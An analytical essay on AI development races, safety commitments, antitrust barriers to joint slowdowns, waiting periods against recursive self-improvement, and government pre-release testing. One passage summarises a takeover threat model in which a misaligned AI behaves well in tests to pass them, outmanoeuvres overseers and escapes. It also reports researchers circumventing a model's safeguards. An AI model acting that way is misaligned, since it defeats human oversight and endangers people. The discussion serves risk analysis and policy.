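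A simplified example with invented numbers shows why firms may skip even a perfect test. The market is worth 10 in each of two periods. There is a 20% chance the technology is unsafe, in which case the firms that released it early owe total damages of 45, split by market share. If only one firm releases early, it has the whole market in the first period and keeps 70% of it in the second.

| | First firm earns | Second firm earns |
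|---|---|---|
| Both test first | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Only the first firm releases early | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| Both release early | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Each firm earns more by releasing early, whatever the other does. So both release early, and each earns 3.5 instead of the 4 it would have earned if both had waited. They do this even though they would have learned everything from the test and, in this example, pay for all the damage.

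Competing firms can also be too slow to release. If tests are poor and the two technologies are almost identical, each firm would like the other to release first and discover the dangers at its own expense. Choi and colleagues find that fewer firms may then release early than would maximize the two firms' combined earnings. As the chance of danger rises, the outcome shifts from a race to this hesitation, and finally to both firms waiting because the risk is too high. A race is therefore most likely when the danger is real but fairly improbable, like the 5% chance in the earlier examples.

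In some cases, each firm rushes if it expects the other to rush and waits if it expects the other to wait, so either outcome can sustain itself. Choi and colleagues call the bad outcome, where both rush, a race driven by fear of missing out. Good evidence that its rival is still testing might be enough for a firm in such a race to wait as well.

In their analysis, making firms liable for a suitable share of the harm would correct the timing of a single firm's release but would not by itself stop a race between two firms. They suggest reducing the first-mover advantage and the similarity between models, but admit that governments may have few ways to do either, which leaves direct regulation based on risk.

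### Promises that depend on rivals

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its best-known safety commitment, a pledge to pause training or delay deployment whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Qi quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that holding back alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if other companies carried on. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead.

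Qi counts the change as direct confirmation of the theory. Oddly, the two-firm example gives Kaplan's argument little support. If one firm credibly promises not to release before 2.40, its only rival no longer needs to hurry. The rival does best by waiting until just before 2.40, when it can still be first with a much better product. Both releases are safer, and the firm that made the promise still earns 0.29, the same as in the race.

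Kaplan's argument is stronger when there are several competitors. If two firms remain uncommitted, they race each other, and a third firm's promise changes nothing. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, Google, xAI, Meta and Chinese developers.

Automated AI research would strengthen his case. 80,000 Hours (2026) points out in a podcast episode that a company that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind. If its rival's AI models were doing all the research around the clock, the same pause might put it several months behind. Unlike Kaplan, 80,000 Hours concludes that somebody must set rules for every company at once. It objects that each developer currently sets its own limits, grades its own models and can change the limits whenever it likes. The February revision is a good example of such a change, whatever the reasons for it.

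Anthropic still withheld Mythos that spring and later postponed a training run, so a company can evidently accept some delay without a binding agreement, particularly when it is ahead. But in February Anthropic had given up its promise to delay when it is not ahead, which is when outsiders would most need that promise.

OpenAI had already made its own safeguards depend partly on its competitors. Its April 2025 revision of the Preparedness Framework says that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI attached four conditions. It would:

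- confirm rigorously that the risks had really changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause attracted criticism as soon as it appeared. According to The Decoder, it came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. 80,000 Hours paraphrases the clause as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well", which leaves out all four conditions. OpenAI's reasoning has some force, because withholding a dangerous ability from one company's customers protects few people if the ability is already freely available elsewhere.

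The conditions are weaker than they look because OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. The third is also easy to satisfy in a race, because once a careless rival has released its system, one more release may add little to the total risk. If every developer adopted the same clause, each could end up only slightly more careful than the least careful one.

### Agreements to slow down

Competing developers could avoid a race by agreeing to wait, but in the United States that may be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts use two tests. They condemn some agreements outright, including "naked" agreements, which competitors make only to restrict output. They judge restrictions that are part of a legitimate collaboration under the "rule of reason," weighing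 the benefits to competition against the harm.

The choice between these tests probably decides the case. An agreement to slow AI development looks like a restriction of output, and the firm thinks a safety argument is unlikely to save an agreement that a court classes as naked. Companies would face much less legal risk if they paid for safety research together but each chose its own timetable, though existing law on joint research would protect them only partially.

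Even under the gentler test, courts may give safety little weight. One antitrust expert consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) says that a 1978 Supreme Court decision about professional engineers arguably prevents courts from weighing other kinds of benefits against lost competition. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, disagrees. According to Clubic, he argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition, and that the law protects restrictions necessary to a legitimate joint project.

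Amodei recognised the problem when he called for slower development in September 2026. He wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes his request for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broader exemption that would let them slow down together.

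Six days after Amodei's essay, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The users allege that the companies agreed to slow down, which reduced the value of the users' subscriptions. They want damages and a court order against joint limits on the pace of development, computing power or release dates, according to Arab48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026). They do not object to a company slowing down by itself.

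Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. These include Amodei's remark about needing a waiver and a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that his company would not wait for one. According to Arab48, the complaint also refers to contacts between the companies from July onward. Praising a rival's essay is very different from agreeing on a release date, and no court had ruled on the claims when the suit was filed. But the case shows executives that they can be sued for discussing a slowdown in public.

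Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption were seeking barriers to protect themselves from challengers, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, saw no need for an exemption just to talk about safety, and said his company had been having such talks with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

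Lehane and Amodei may both be right, because they are talking about different things. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 government statement that lets companies share technical information about cyberattacks. That statement would be a useful model for sharing newly found vulnerabilities or test methods, but it doesn't necessarily cover agreements on the pace of development or release dates. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, says companies do not need to coordinate to deliver safe products. That is true of a company willing to lose customers to a faster rival, but it doesn't resolve the problem in Choi and colleagues' analysis, where each firm would wait if the other did.

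The suspicion of joint standards has a precedent. European carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion, Clubic reports. AI developers could similarly misuse a common testing standard by agreeing that nobody will test more than the minimum.

John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the AI companies weakened their legal position by talking about slowing down. They could instead have proposed developing safety procedures together, which would have delayed releases as a result. That wording would help only if the procedures were real, because a court would still look at whether the agreement reduced output.

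Most of the Chamber's experts opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. A company can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. The department relaunched this programme in July 2026, but four weeks later it withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). A developer that relied on such a letter to delay a model could lose the letter's protection while the agreement was still in force.

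## Waiting periods, and which stage they should delay

Developers risk a lawsuit if they agree among themselves to slow down, but they can ask for a law that makes all of them wait. Amodei asked for one in his essay of 30 November 2026. Under his proposal, a company that has finished training a frontier model could not use it to build more capable models for 60 to 90 days. The wait alone would not stop the company from selling the model.

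The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model builds its successor without human involvement, the successor builds another, and so on. Amodei thinks today's models cannot do this but may soon be able to. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to the plan, reports that he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait would keep the process from speeding up out of control and give people time to study a model before it helps build the next one.

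AI already speeds up AI research. In November, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and estimated that perhaps 80% of the speedup came from AI doing AI research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so other researchers cannot check the estimate.

In the essay, Amodei makes this "speed limit" one of five principles for legislation. The others are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and slower progress at the frontier generally. He presents the five as an early outline, and many details of the waiting period are still undecided.

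### What Anthropic's trial blocks

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait, which Amodei calls an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at developing future models, according to The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself*. Research on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

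The exemption lets the company use its best model to look for dangers in that model. It also covers some emergencies, since staff could use the new model immediately to fix a security hole. But much research serves both safety and capability. For example, a tool that finds errors in training code could make the next model both safer and more capable. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which projects are exempt.

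A law would have to define when the waiting period starts. If it starts at the end of training, staff could use an unfinished checkpoint for research before then, unless the law covers checkpoints too. The regulator would also need to know the start date, which a developer could prove by filing a digital fingerprint of the finished weights.

If the rule applies only to models that "advance the frontier", a developer might release a series of small updates and claim that none of them qualifies. Barring only the model's developer from using it for research would not help much either, because a rival could use it for research once it is on sale.

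Anthropic's 14-day wait is short for testing, since it contains only ten business days. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods (miclchen, *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*). METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025 and spent three of those weeks on active evaluation. A 60-day wait would leave time for ordinary evaluations and some repeat tests after repairs, but the sessions of a laboratory trial like the one with 153 beginners would take up nearly all of it.

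### The six-week training delay

Anthropic's postponement of pretraining from November to January is different because there was no new model yet to test or restrict. The company wanted to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. According to The Straits Times, Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

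He called the six weeks "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Critics doubted that the delay was a sacrifice. Freedom Bunker quotes one who accused Anthropic of missing its schedule and presenting the delay as restraint.

There is some evidence against that. Anthropic had already disclosed in its prospectus in October that it had chosen to postpone pretraining by more than a month to protect the weights from theft. Tech Trenches accepts that a delay probably did happen, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. However, nobody outside the company saw the original November date or can tell when the work is good enough for the pause to end. Anthropic sets that standard itself and decides when it has been met.

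### The gap between the company and the public

A developer can also test a model for months before selling it while its own staff use it from the first day. Eli Lifland, who wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei, argues in AI Futures Notes that such a delay may do more harm than good. He worries about an AI takeover, either by a model pursuing aims that no human shares or by one acting for a small group of people.

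In his account, a company first uses a model internally to automate AI research, and that model builds a more capable one. The second model might be able to take over once it is released to the public. A check just before release may still be too late, because the first model may already have shaped the second one's aims. If the first model was misaligned, the dangerous step happened inside the company months before the check.

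Lifland illustrates this with the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, in which a model called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December, the leaders of the company and the government defer to Agent-5. One of its descendants kills humanity in 2030, but by then it has long been too late to intervene.

He gives several reasons why a check before release would probably fail to stop such a model. The model might behave well in tests to pass them, and might outmanoeuvre the people who want to hold it back. Competing companies and countries would be eager to use it. It might also escape, or somebody might steal the weights and release them.

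During the delay, only a few people have access to the best models, and outside safety researchers can't study them or use them in their work.

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR agrees that tests before release can prevent many harms, but argues that internal use can also be dangerous and that even storing a powerful model's weights creates a risk of theft. METR therefore wants developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it and to test for dangerous abilities earlier.

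Lifland concedes that a delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. He finds the effect unclear over one to five years and thinks delay is likely to be harmful over longer periods. Biology may need more caution than cybersecurity because defenders in biology are probably at a greater disadvantage. But developers can also block biological requests with less harm to defenders, which weakens the case for withholding the whole model.

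He also considers always keeping public models well behind internal ones, to give defenders the largest possible lead. This might be the best near-term protection against misuse, but it would be costly and could backfire if somebody later released a much better model.

The drawback of early release that he takes most seriously is that other companies can use a public model to automate their own AI research or train their models on its answers, which speeds up the field and shrinks the leader's advantage. He guesses that the benefits of early release are larger, and notes that Anthropic has begun trying to block such use.

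His argument is strong against a long release delay that lets internal research continue as before. It is weaker against a few weeks of tests on a model that can do little to automate research, because the gap stays small and the main danger may be an attack on a hospital.

Delaying internal use addresses his main objection. He wants companies to publicly release models that can nearly or fully automate AI research before using them for that purpose. Amodei's rule allows this order because it restricts only the developer's research.

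### Why a wait delays progress by more than its own length

Suppose a company has just finished model A and plans to build B, C and D. Each would take 120 days at the research speed the company had before A, and each new model, including A, doubles the speed. With no waiting period, B takes 60 days, C takes 30 and D takes 15, so D is ready on day 105.

Now suppose the company must wait 30 days before using each new model in its research. It spends the first 30 days working with A's predecessor, which does a quarter of the work on B. Model A then does the rest in 45 days, so B is ready on day 75 instead of day 60. The company loses another 15 days on C and 15 more on D.

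| Wait after each model | D is ready | Total delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | Day 105 | None |
| 30 days | Day 150 | 45 days |
| 60 days | Day 180 | 75 days |

The total delay is longer than a single wait because the wait applies to each model, but shorter than the sum of the waits because research continues with the older model. Doubling the wait to 60 days adds less delay than the first 30 days did. The company then finishes D before it may use C, so the last 30 days of C's wait add no delay.

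A December 2026 simulation by Gould and Bostock follows the same pattern. In their results, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days, or 2.1 days of delay per day of waiting. A 14-day wait delays it by 37 days, or 2.6 per day of waiting.

The size of the effect depends on how much better models speed up research. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, offers an equation that can be used to test this. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a period that begins when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at almost all mental work. The speed of progress at any moment is:

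constant × research speed with the model in use × √(computing power for research)

In his main scenario, the period lasts 18 months at full speed. The best model makes research ten times faster by the end, and computing power doubles every six months. If researchers may use a model only after it reaches a given age, the equation gives these delays:

| Minimum age of the model | Delay at the end of the period |
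|---|---|
| 14 days | 23 days |
| 60 days | 78 days |
| 90 days | 107 days |
| 9 months | 7.6 months |
| 21 months | 12 months |

Gould and Bostock's delays are about 1.6 times as long as these for both waits they report. The effect changes with the length of the wait in the same way under both approaches, but its size differs, and so do the endpoints.

Gan's equation also limits how far a very short wait can delay the endpoint. If better models make research *M* times faster over the period, each day of waiting delays the endpoint by at most ln *M* days, which is 2.3 days if research becomes ten times faster and 0.7 if it becomes twice as fast. A waiting period therefore has the strongest effect in the situation Amodei worries about, and much less effect if AI helps researchers only modestly. The equation treats progress as smooth, but models arrive one at a time, so exact dates matter more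 in practice.

### A nine-month lag

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given capability level are developed in a country or worldwide. One option the group lists is making companies use older models for AI research. This option is a stronger form of Amodei's rule. In the group's example the models are nine months old, so researchers working on capabilities in October would use the best model from January, even if customers already had its successors.

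In Gan's equation, the nine-month lag delays the endpoint by 7.6 months, about twice as much as a 90-day wait would. The lag would need to be 21 months to delay the endpoint by a year. With a lag that long, researchers work with very old models, but their computing power has grown several times over in the meantime.

The longer lag gives people more time to study each model before it helps build others. By then, outsiders may have used it for months and found faults that no test revealed. As with the shorter wait, a regulator would have to check which model the company's capability researchers are using. The company would have more incentive to cheat, because a model nine months newer is a much bigger advantage than one two weeks newer.

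### What the internal wait costs

Customers can still buy the current model on time, so they lose only later, when its successors arrive late. Under the earlier assumption that AI adds 0.5 percentage points to US growth each year, delaying the whole path of AI progress by three months costs $37.5 billion a year. A 60-day wait that delays progress by 78 days would cost about $32 billion a year, and one that delays it by 126 days would cost about $52 billion. The loss would be larger if self-improving AI made the economy grow much faster than this.

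The company also loses some knowledge, because its researchers learn how a model behaves by giving it real work. Lifland accepts that this can help them assess the model's alignment, but he would rather they learn it in settings where less is at stake than in AI research. Anthropic's exemption for safety work recovers part of the benefit.

How far a waiting period sets a developer back against its competitors depends on whether they have to wait too. Only Anthropic has to observe its own 14-day wait, which delays it by 23 to 37 days on the two estimates above. A law would make every American developer wait, and the leader would start its waiting period first, so their order need not change. This may explain why Anthropic adopted a much shorter wait than the one it wants Congress to impose.

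Foreign developers would not have to wait. Amodei estimates that the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months. A delay of 78 to 126 days would use up between a fifth and two-thirds of that. The lead may also be smaller than he thinks. According to Freedom Bunker, a Chinese model published in early November, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked only 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. A single index is weak evidence about the whole frontier or about which country would automate research faster.

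### Delay reduces risk only through the work done during it

Gan also asks how much safety a delay buys. The catastrophe in his model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. The hazard, roughly the chance that this happens in a given month, is:

hazard = (danger of operating the current model + danger per step forward × speed of progress) × e^(−*S*)

*S* stands for what researchers have learned about making AI safe, and research affects the risk only through *S*. Raising *S* by 0.69 halves the hazard of every later model.

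In this model, a delay reduces risk only if researchers use the time for safety work. Otherwise, a company that takes twice as long to advance spreads the danger of each step over more months without reducing the total. It also operates dangerous models for longer, which adds to the risk.

Gan takes his numbers from the AI Futures Project's judgments. At full speed, the 18 months carry a 75% risk of catastrophe, which would fall to 40% if outside assessors limited the companies' risk. Gan treats this as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start. He calculates that, to produce the same result, a month of safety research at its usual 5% share of computing power would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard.

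The figures below are calculated with his formula for a single 60-day pause in capability research at the start of the period, after which development follows its original course.

| Use of computing power during the pause | Later hazard removed per month | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Customers get all of it | 4.2% | 72% |
| Safety research keeps 5%, customers get the rest | 8.3% | 69% |
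| Safety research also gets the share freed by the pause | 17% | 62% |
| Safety research gets all of it | 21% | 58% |

Even the first row shows some benefit, because Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no computing power of its own. A company can learn from studying the models its customers use. Returns have diminished by the last row, where safety research gets 20 times its usual computing power but produces only 2.7 times as much knowledge.

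Unlike this pause, a waiting period lets capability research continue with the older model. The company gains little more than calendar time unless it moves staff or computing power to safety. Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to safety work during its six-week training delay, and its 14-day trial exempts safety researchers so that they can use the new model first.

The 75% starting point is much higher than the median estimates of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers. If the risk at full speed were 10% and safety research were equally productive, a 60-day pause would reduce it to about 8.5% with the usual safety share, or to 7% if safety research also got the freed computing power.

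Nobody has measured the 8.3% figure. If safety research were half as productive, the 60-day pause in the third row would lower the risk only from 75% to about 69%. If the research achieved nothing, the pause would slightly raise the risk.

Three-quarters of the danger in Gan's scenario falls in the last three months, when models are most capable and improve fastest. An early pause adds little risk, because operating the first model carries a hazard of only about 0.2% a month. At the end of the full-speed path, operating the current model carries a hazard of about 60% a month even if progress has stopped, or a 45% chance of catastrophe within a month. A pause that starts only then is too late unless the developer also stops running the model.

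### How long a rival allows

Both the danger from AI and competition from rivals limit the length of a delay. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. If the leader stopped, the rival would need about a year to catch up, because it would also have to make the remaining progress without a leader to follow.

Gan uses this one-year period as a deadline. Each level of capability must arrive no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because otherwise a rival could take the lead at that level. He also caps the hazard at 4.9% a month for three companies combined, near the AI Futures Project's example of 1% a month for each.

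By the end of the period, the hazard of operating the final model, without any safety knowledge, would be 57 times that limit. The shortest time in which a company could learn enough to comply is:

time needed = ln(unprotected hazard / limit) / fastest monthly gain in safety knowledge

If the company uses all its computing power for safety research, *S* rises by 0.236 a month. *S* must reach ln 57, or 4.05, which takes 17.2 months. The deadline is 30 months (the original 18 plus 12), which seems to leave plenty of time.

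But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan's estimate, even 30 months of only safety research would be too short. No rule could then both keep danger within the limit and preserve the company's lead over its rival. The true minimum is higher than 57%, because the company also needs computing power to develop its models.

Gan proposes that the company spend its delay on safety research alone and then follow its original development path. In his scenario, computing power quadruples in a year, so a company that starts a year late can repeat its original progress with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It can use the rest for safety research or for serving customers.

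If safety research is 69% as productive as estimated, a year of learning followed by this catch-up keeps both promises, and the risk of catastrophe falls to 8%. But if all the spare computing power goes to safety, customers get no service for the full 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If safety research is as productive as estimated, 7.5 months of learning is enough, and the loss falls to 4.1%.

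These pauses are much longer than Amodei's 60 to 90 days, and they stop capability research completely. The model also assumes that the company follows the rule and that the rival doesn't respond to the delay. The exact percentages deserve little confidence, but the model shows that advocates of delay most need to measure how much danger a month of safety research removes.

### A fixed wait or a review at each stage

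OpenAI ties a model's progress to evidence at each stage, from training to release. The wait can be short or last for months, depending on how soon the reviewers are satisfied.

Suppose nine in ten new models need 20 days of examination and the tenth, a dangerous one, needs 120. Under a fixed 60-day wait, the nine wait 40 days longer than necessary, and the company starts using the dangerous one 60 days too soon. With honest reviews, every model gets the time it needs, and the average wait is 30 days.

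The comparison changes if the reviewers rush. They might approve every model after 20 days, and the company would then start using the tenth model 100 days too soon. OpenAI's leadership decides whether its own safeguards are sufficient, even as rivals are releasing models. With a fixed wait, the company doesn't control the timing.

Gan draws a similar distinction. A rule that fixes how a company uses its computing power also fixes its schedule, but leaves the risk uncertain. Under a limit on risk, the schedule is uncertain instead, and the delay grows if safety research is unproductive. If that research were a quarter as productive as Gan estimates, the company in his scenario would need at least 69 months to comply, by which time a rival would have overtaken it.

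Amodei's proposal combines a waiting period with reviews, because a qualified agency could extend the 60 to 90 days. If the agency extended the wait only for the tenth model, the average would be 66 days, more than twice as long as with honest reviews alone. But a company under pressure could not cut the wait to 20 days.

The power to extend the wait gives the agency great influence over the companies. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei says nothing about controlling the officials who would hold that power. He also fears that rules written around the largest developers would let them shut out newcomers. Limiting the length of extensions and requiring the agency to publish its reasons would reduce both dangers, but a limit would again let a company release its model on a fixed date, whatever the tests had found.

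## Government tests before release

The agency in Amodei's proposal would decide how long each new model stays out of AI research. A government check on public release also needs somebody to make that decision, and lawmakers who want one have to settle five questions:

- Which models does the check cover?
- Who tests them?
- What can the tester see and use?
- How long does the tester have?
- Can anyone stop the release?

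Most laws select models for testing by the amount of computing used to train them. Developers know this amount in advance, but it is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. A law can instead select models by what they can do, but finding that out already requires some testing.

### The rules in force

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | US Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Models above a classified threshold of skill in cyberattacks |
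| Who tests | The developer; the European Commission can add its own tests | The developer | The federal government |
| What the government can see | Documents, the model and its source code, on request | Published reports and summaries of risks from internal use | The model, under confidentiality terms |
| Time before release | None set | None set | Up to 30 days |
| Power to stop a release | Can restrict or withdraw a model | None | None |
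| Type of rule | Compulsory test | Compulsory disclosure | Voluntary test |

Only the EU law makes testing compulsory. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by attacking their safeguards, and to reduce the risks they find. Developers do this work themselves and don't need approval before release.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the threshold. Officials may therefore learn of a model before customers do, but the developer does not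 have to delay the release while they examine it.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the role of outside evaluators. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, such as breaking its own framework, but no state official tests the model. Anthropic supported laws of this kind but argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone is no longer enough.

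President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), told agencies to design a voluntary scheme within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the scheme covers, using secret tests. Developers may then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. A draft of the order had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

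The threshold concerns only cyber skills, so the scheme would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help somebody make a biological weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that major developers might decline to take part, or that 30 days might be too short to find the risks.

### Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing. Ten days after Trump signed it, the government used a different law to force a model off the market.

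Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. On the same day it gave a small group of cyber-defence partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

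A note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the U.S. directive to Anthropic the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Judging by VPN Central's *U.S. Export Control Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Claude Fable 5*, the directive was probably an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. If so, the Commerce Department could act without first publishing a rule.

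Officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that over the next two weeks it gave the same tasks to other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the exploit code, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

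Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the Amazon technique. It blocks the technique over 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests. Researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic had an obvious interest in giving this account, but if it is right, the suspension closed a minor gap that Anthropic could probably have closed while still selling the model.

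The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the department first obtained security commitments. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff to work beside official testers, and computing power for the tests.

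If Fable 5 was worth $60 billion a year more to the US economy than the model before it, as in the earlier example, 19 days without it cost about $3.1 billion. Firms that had already connected it to their software also had to switch to something else without notice, which they don't have to do when a release is late.

On 25 June, before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, news broke that two White House offices had asked the company to limit the model to partners the government approved. It was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies on 26 June and to the public 13 days later, on 9 July.

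This delay had no legal basis beyond the request. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI called the delay voluntary but said it didn't want such a process to become the "long-term default". Refusing may have looked risky because Anthropic's models were still under export controls. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* cites unnamed sources who say that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned Sam Altman to warn him against releasing the model without approval.

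CAISI tested GPT-5.6 further during those 13 days, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI had already spent 700,000 hours of chip time attacking its own safeguards and planned two more weeks of attacks by human testers. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that Altman said the company made "many changes" after talking to the administration. This is some evidence that the extra testing time was useful, though Altman may have had reason to flatter officials who would also see his next model.

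The government gave conflicting accounts of its role. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked to "analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A week later, in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official said of GPT-5.6 that "no such permission is required or granted". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, calls the arrangement an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Neither company could know in advance what it had to show or how long it would wait.

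### What the developers and Congress propose

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for a federal law in June 2026. On 23 July, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced a bill with a third approach, the FRONTIER Act, in the House of Representatives.

| | OpenAI's plan | Anthropic's plan | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | The most capable, with the threshold left to lawmakers | Above 10²⁵ operations, from developers with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for larger developers |
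| Who tests | CAISI | The developer, with an independent evaluator reviewing its work | The developer, with outside auditors for larger companies |
| What the tester can see | The model as customers would get it, with its safeguards | Test results, risk reports and "sufficient access" to the model | Enough for continuing assessment at the very largest developers |
| Time before release | A fixed period, length left to lawmakers | None set | None |
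| Power to stop a release | None | Yes | In an emergency |

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require a CAISI evaluation once the centre has enough expertise. CAISI would examine a model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes. The developer would still decide whether to release the model, but would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

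In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary that borrows the plan's title, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology objects that this makes a "mandatory" test close to advisory. She accepts that publicity and liability can discipline companies in most cases, but argues that if a model helps someone cause a catastrophe, a court can only act afterward. She is right about the worst harms. For lesser ones, a published warning could still be quite effective, because few hospitals would buy a model that government testers had advised against releasing.

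Khan also worries that SB 53 would be lost years before federal tests were ready to take its place. OpenAI wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Congress could do that in a day, but CAISI would need years to develop its tests. CAISI is not yet established in law, although in June the House science committee approved a bill to do so, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

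Anthropic bases its proposal on aviation. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, qualified third parties would test AI models for cyber and biological risks, loss of human control and automated AI research, and a government agency could block a model or pull it from the market. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. Anthropic suggests that governments could begin with a lighter version of the system while evaluators gain experience.

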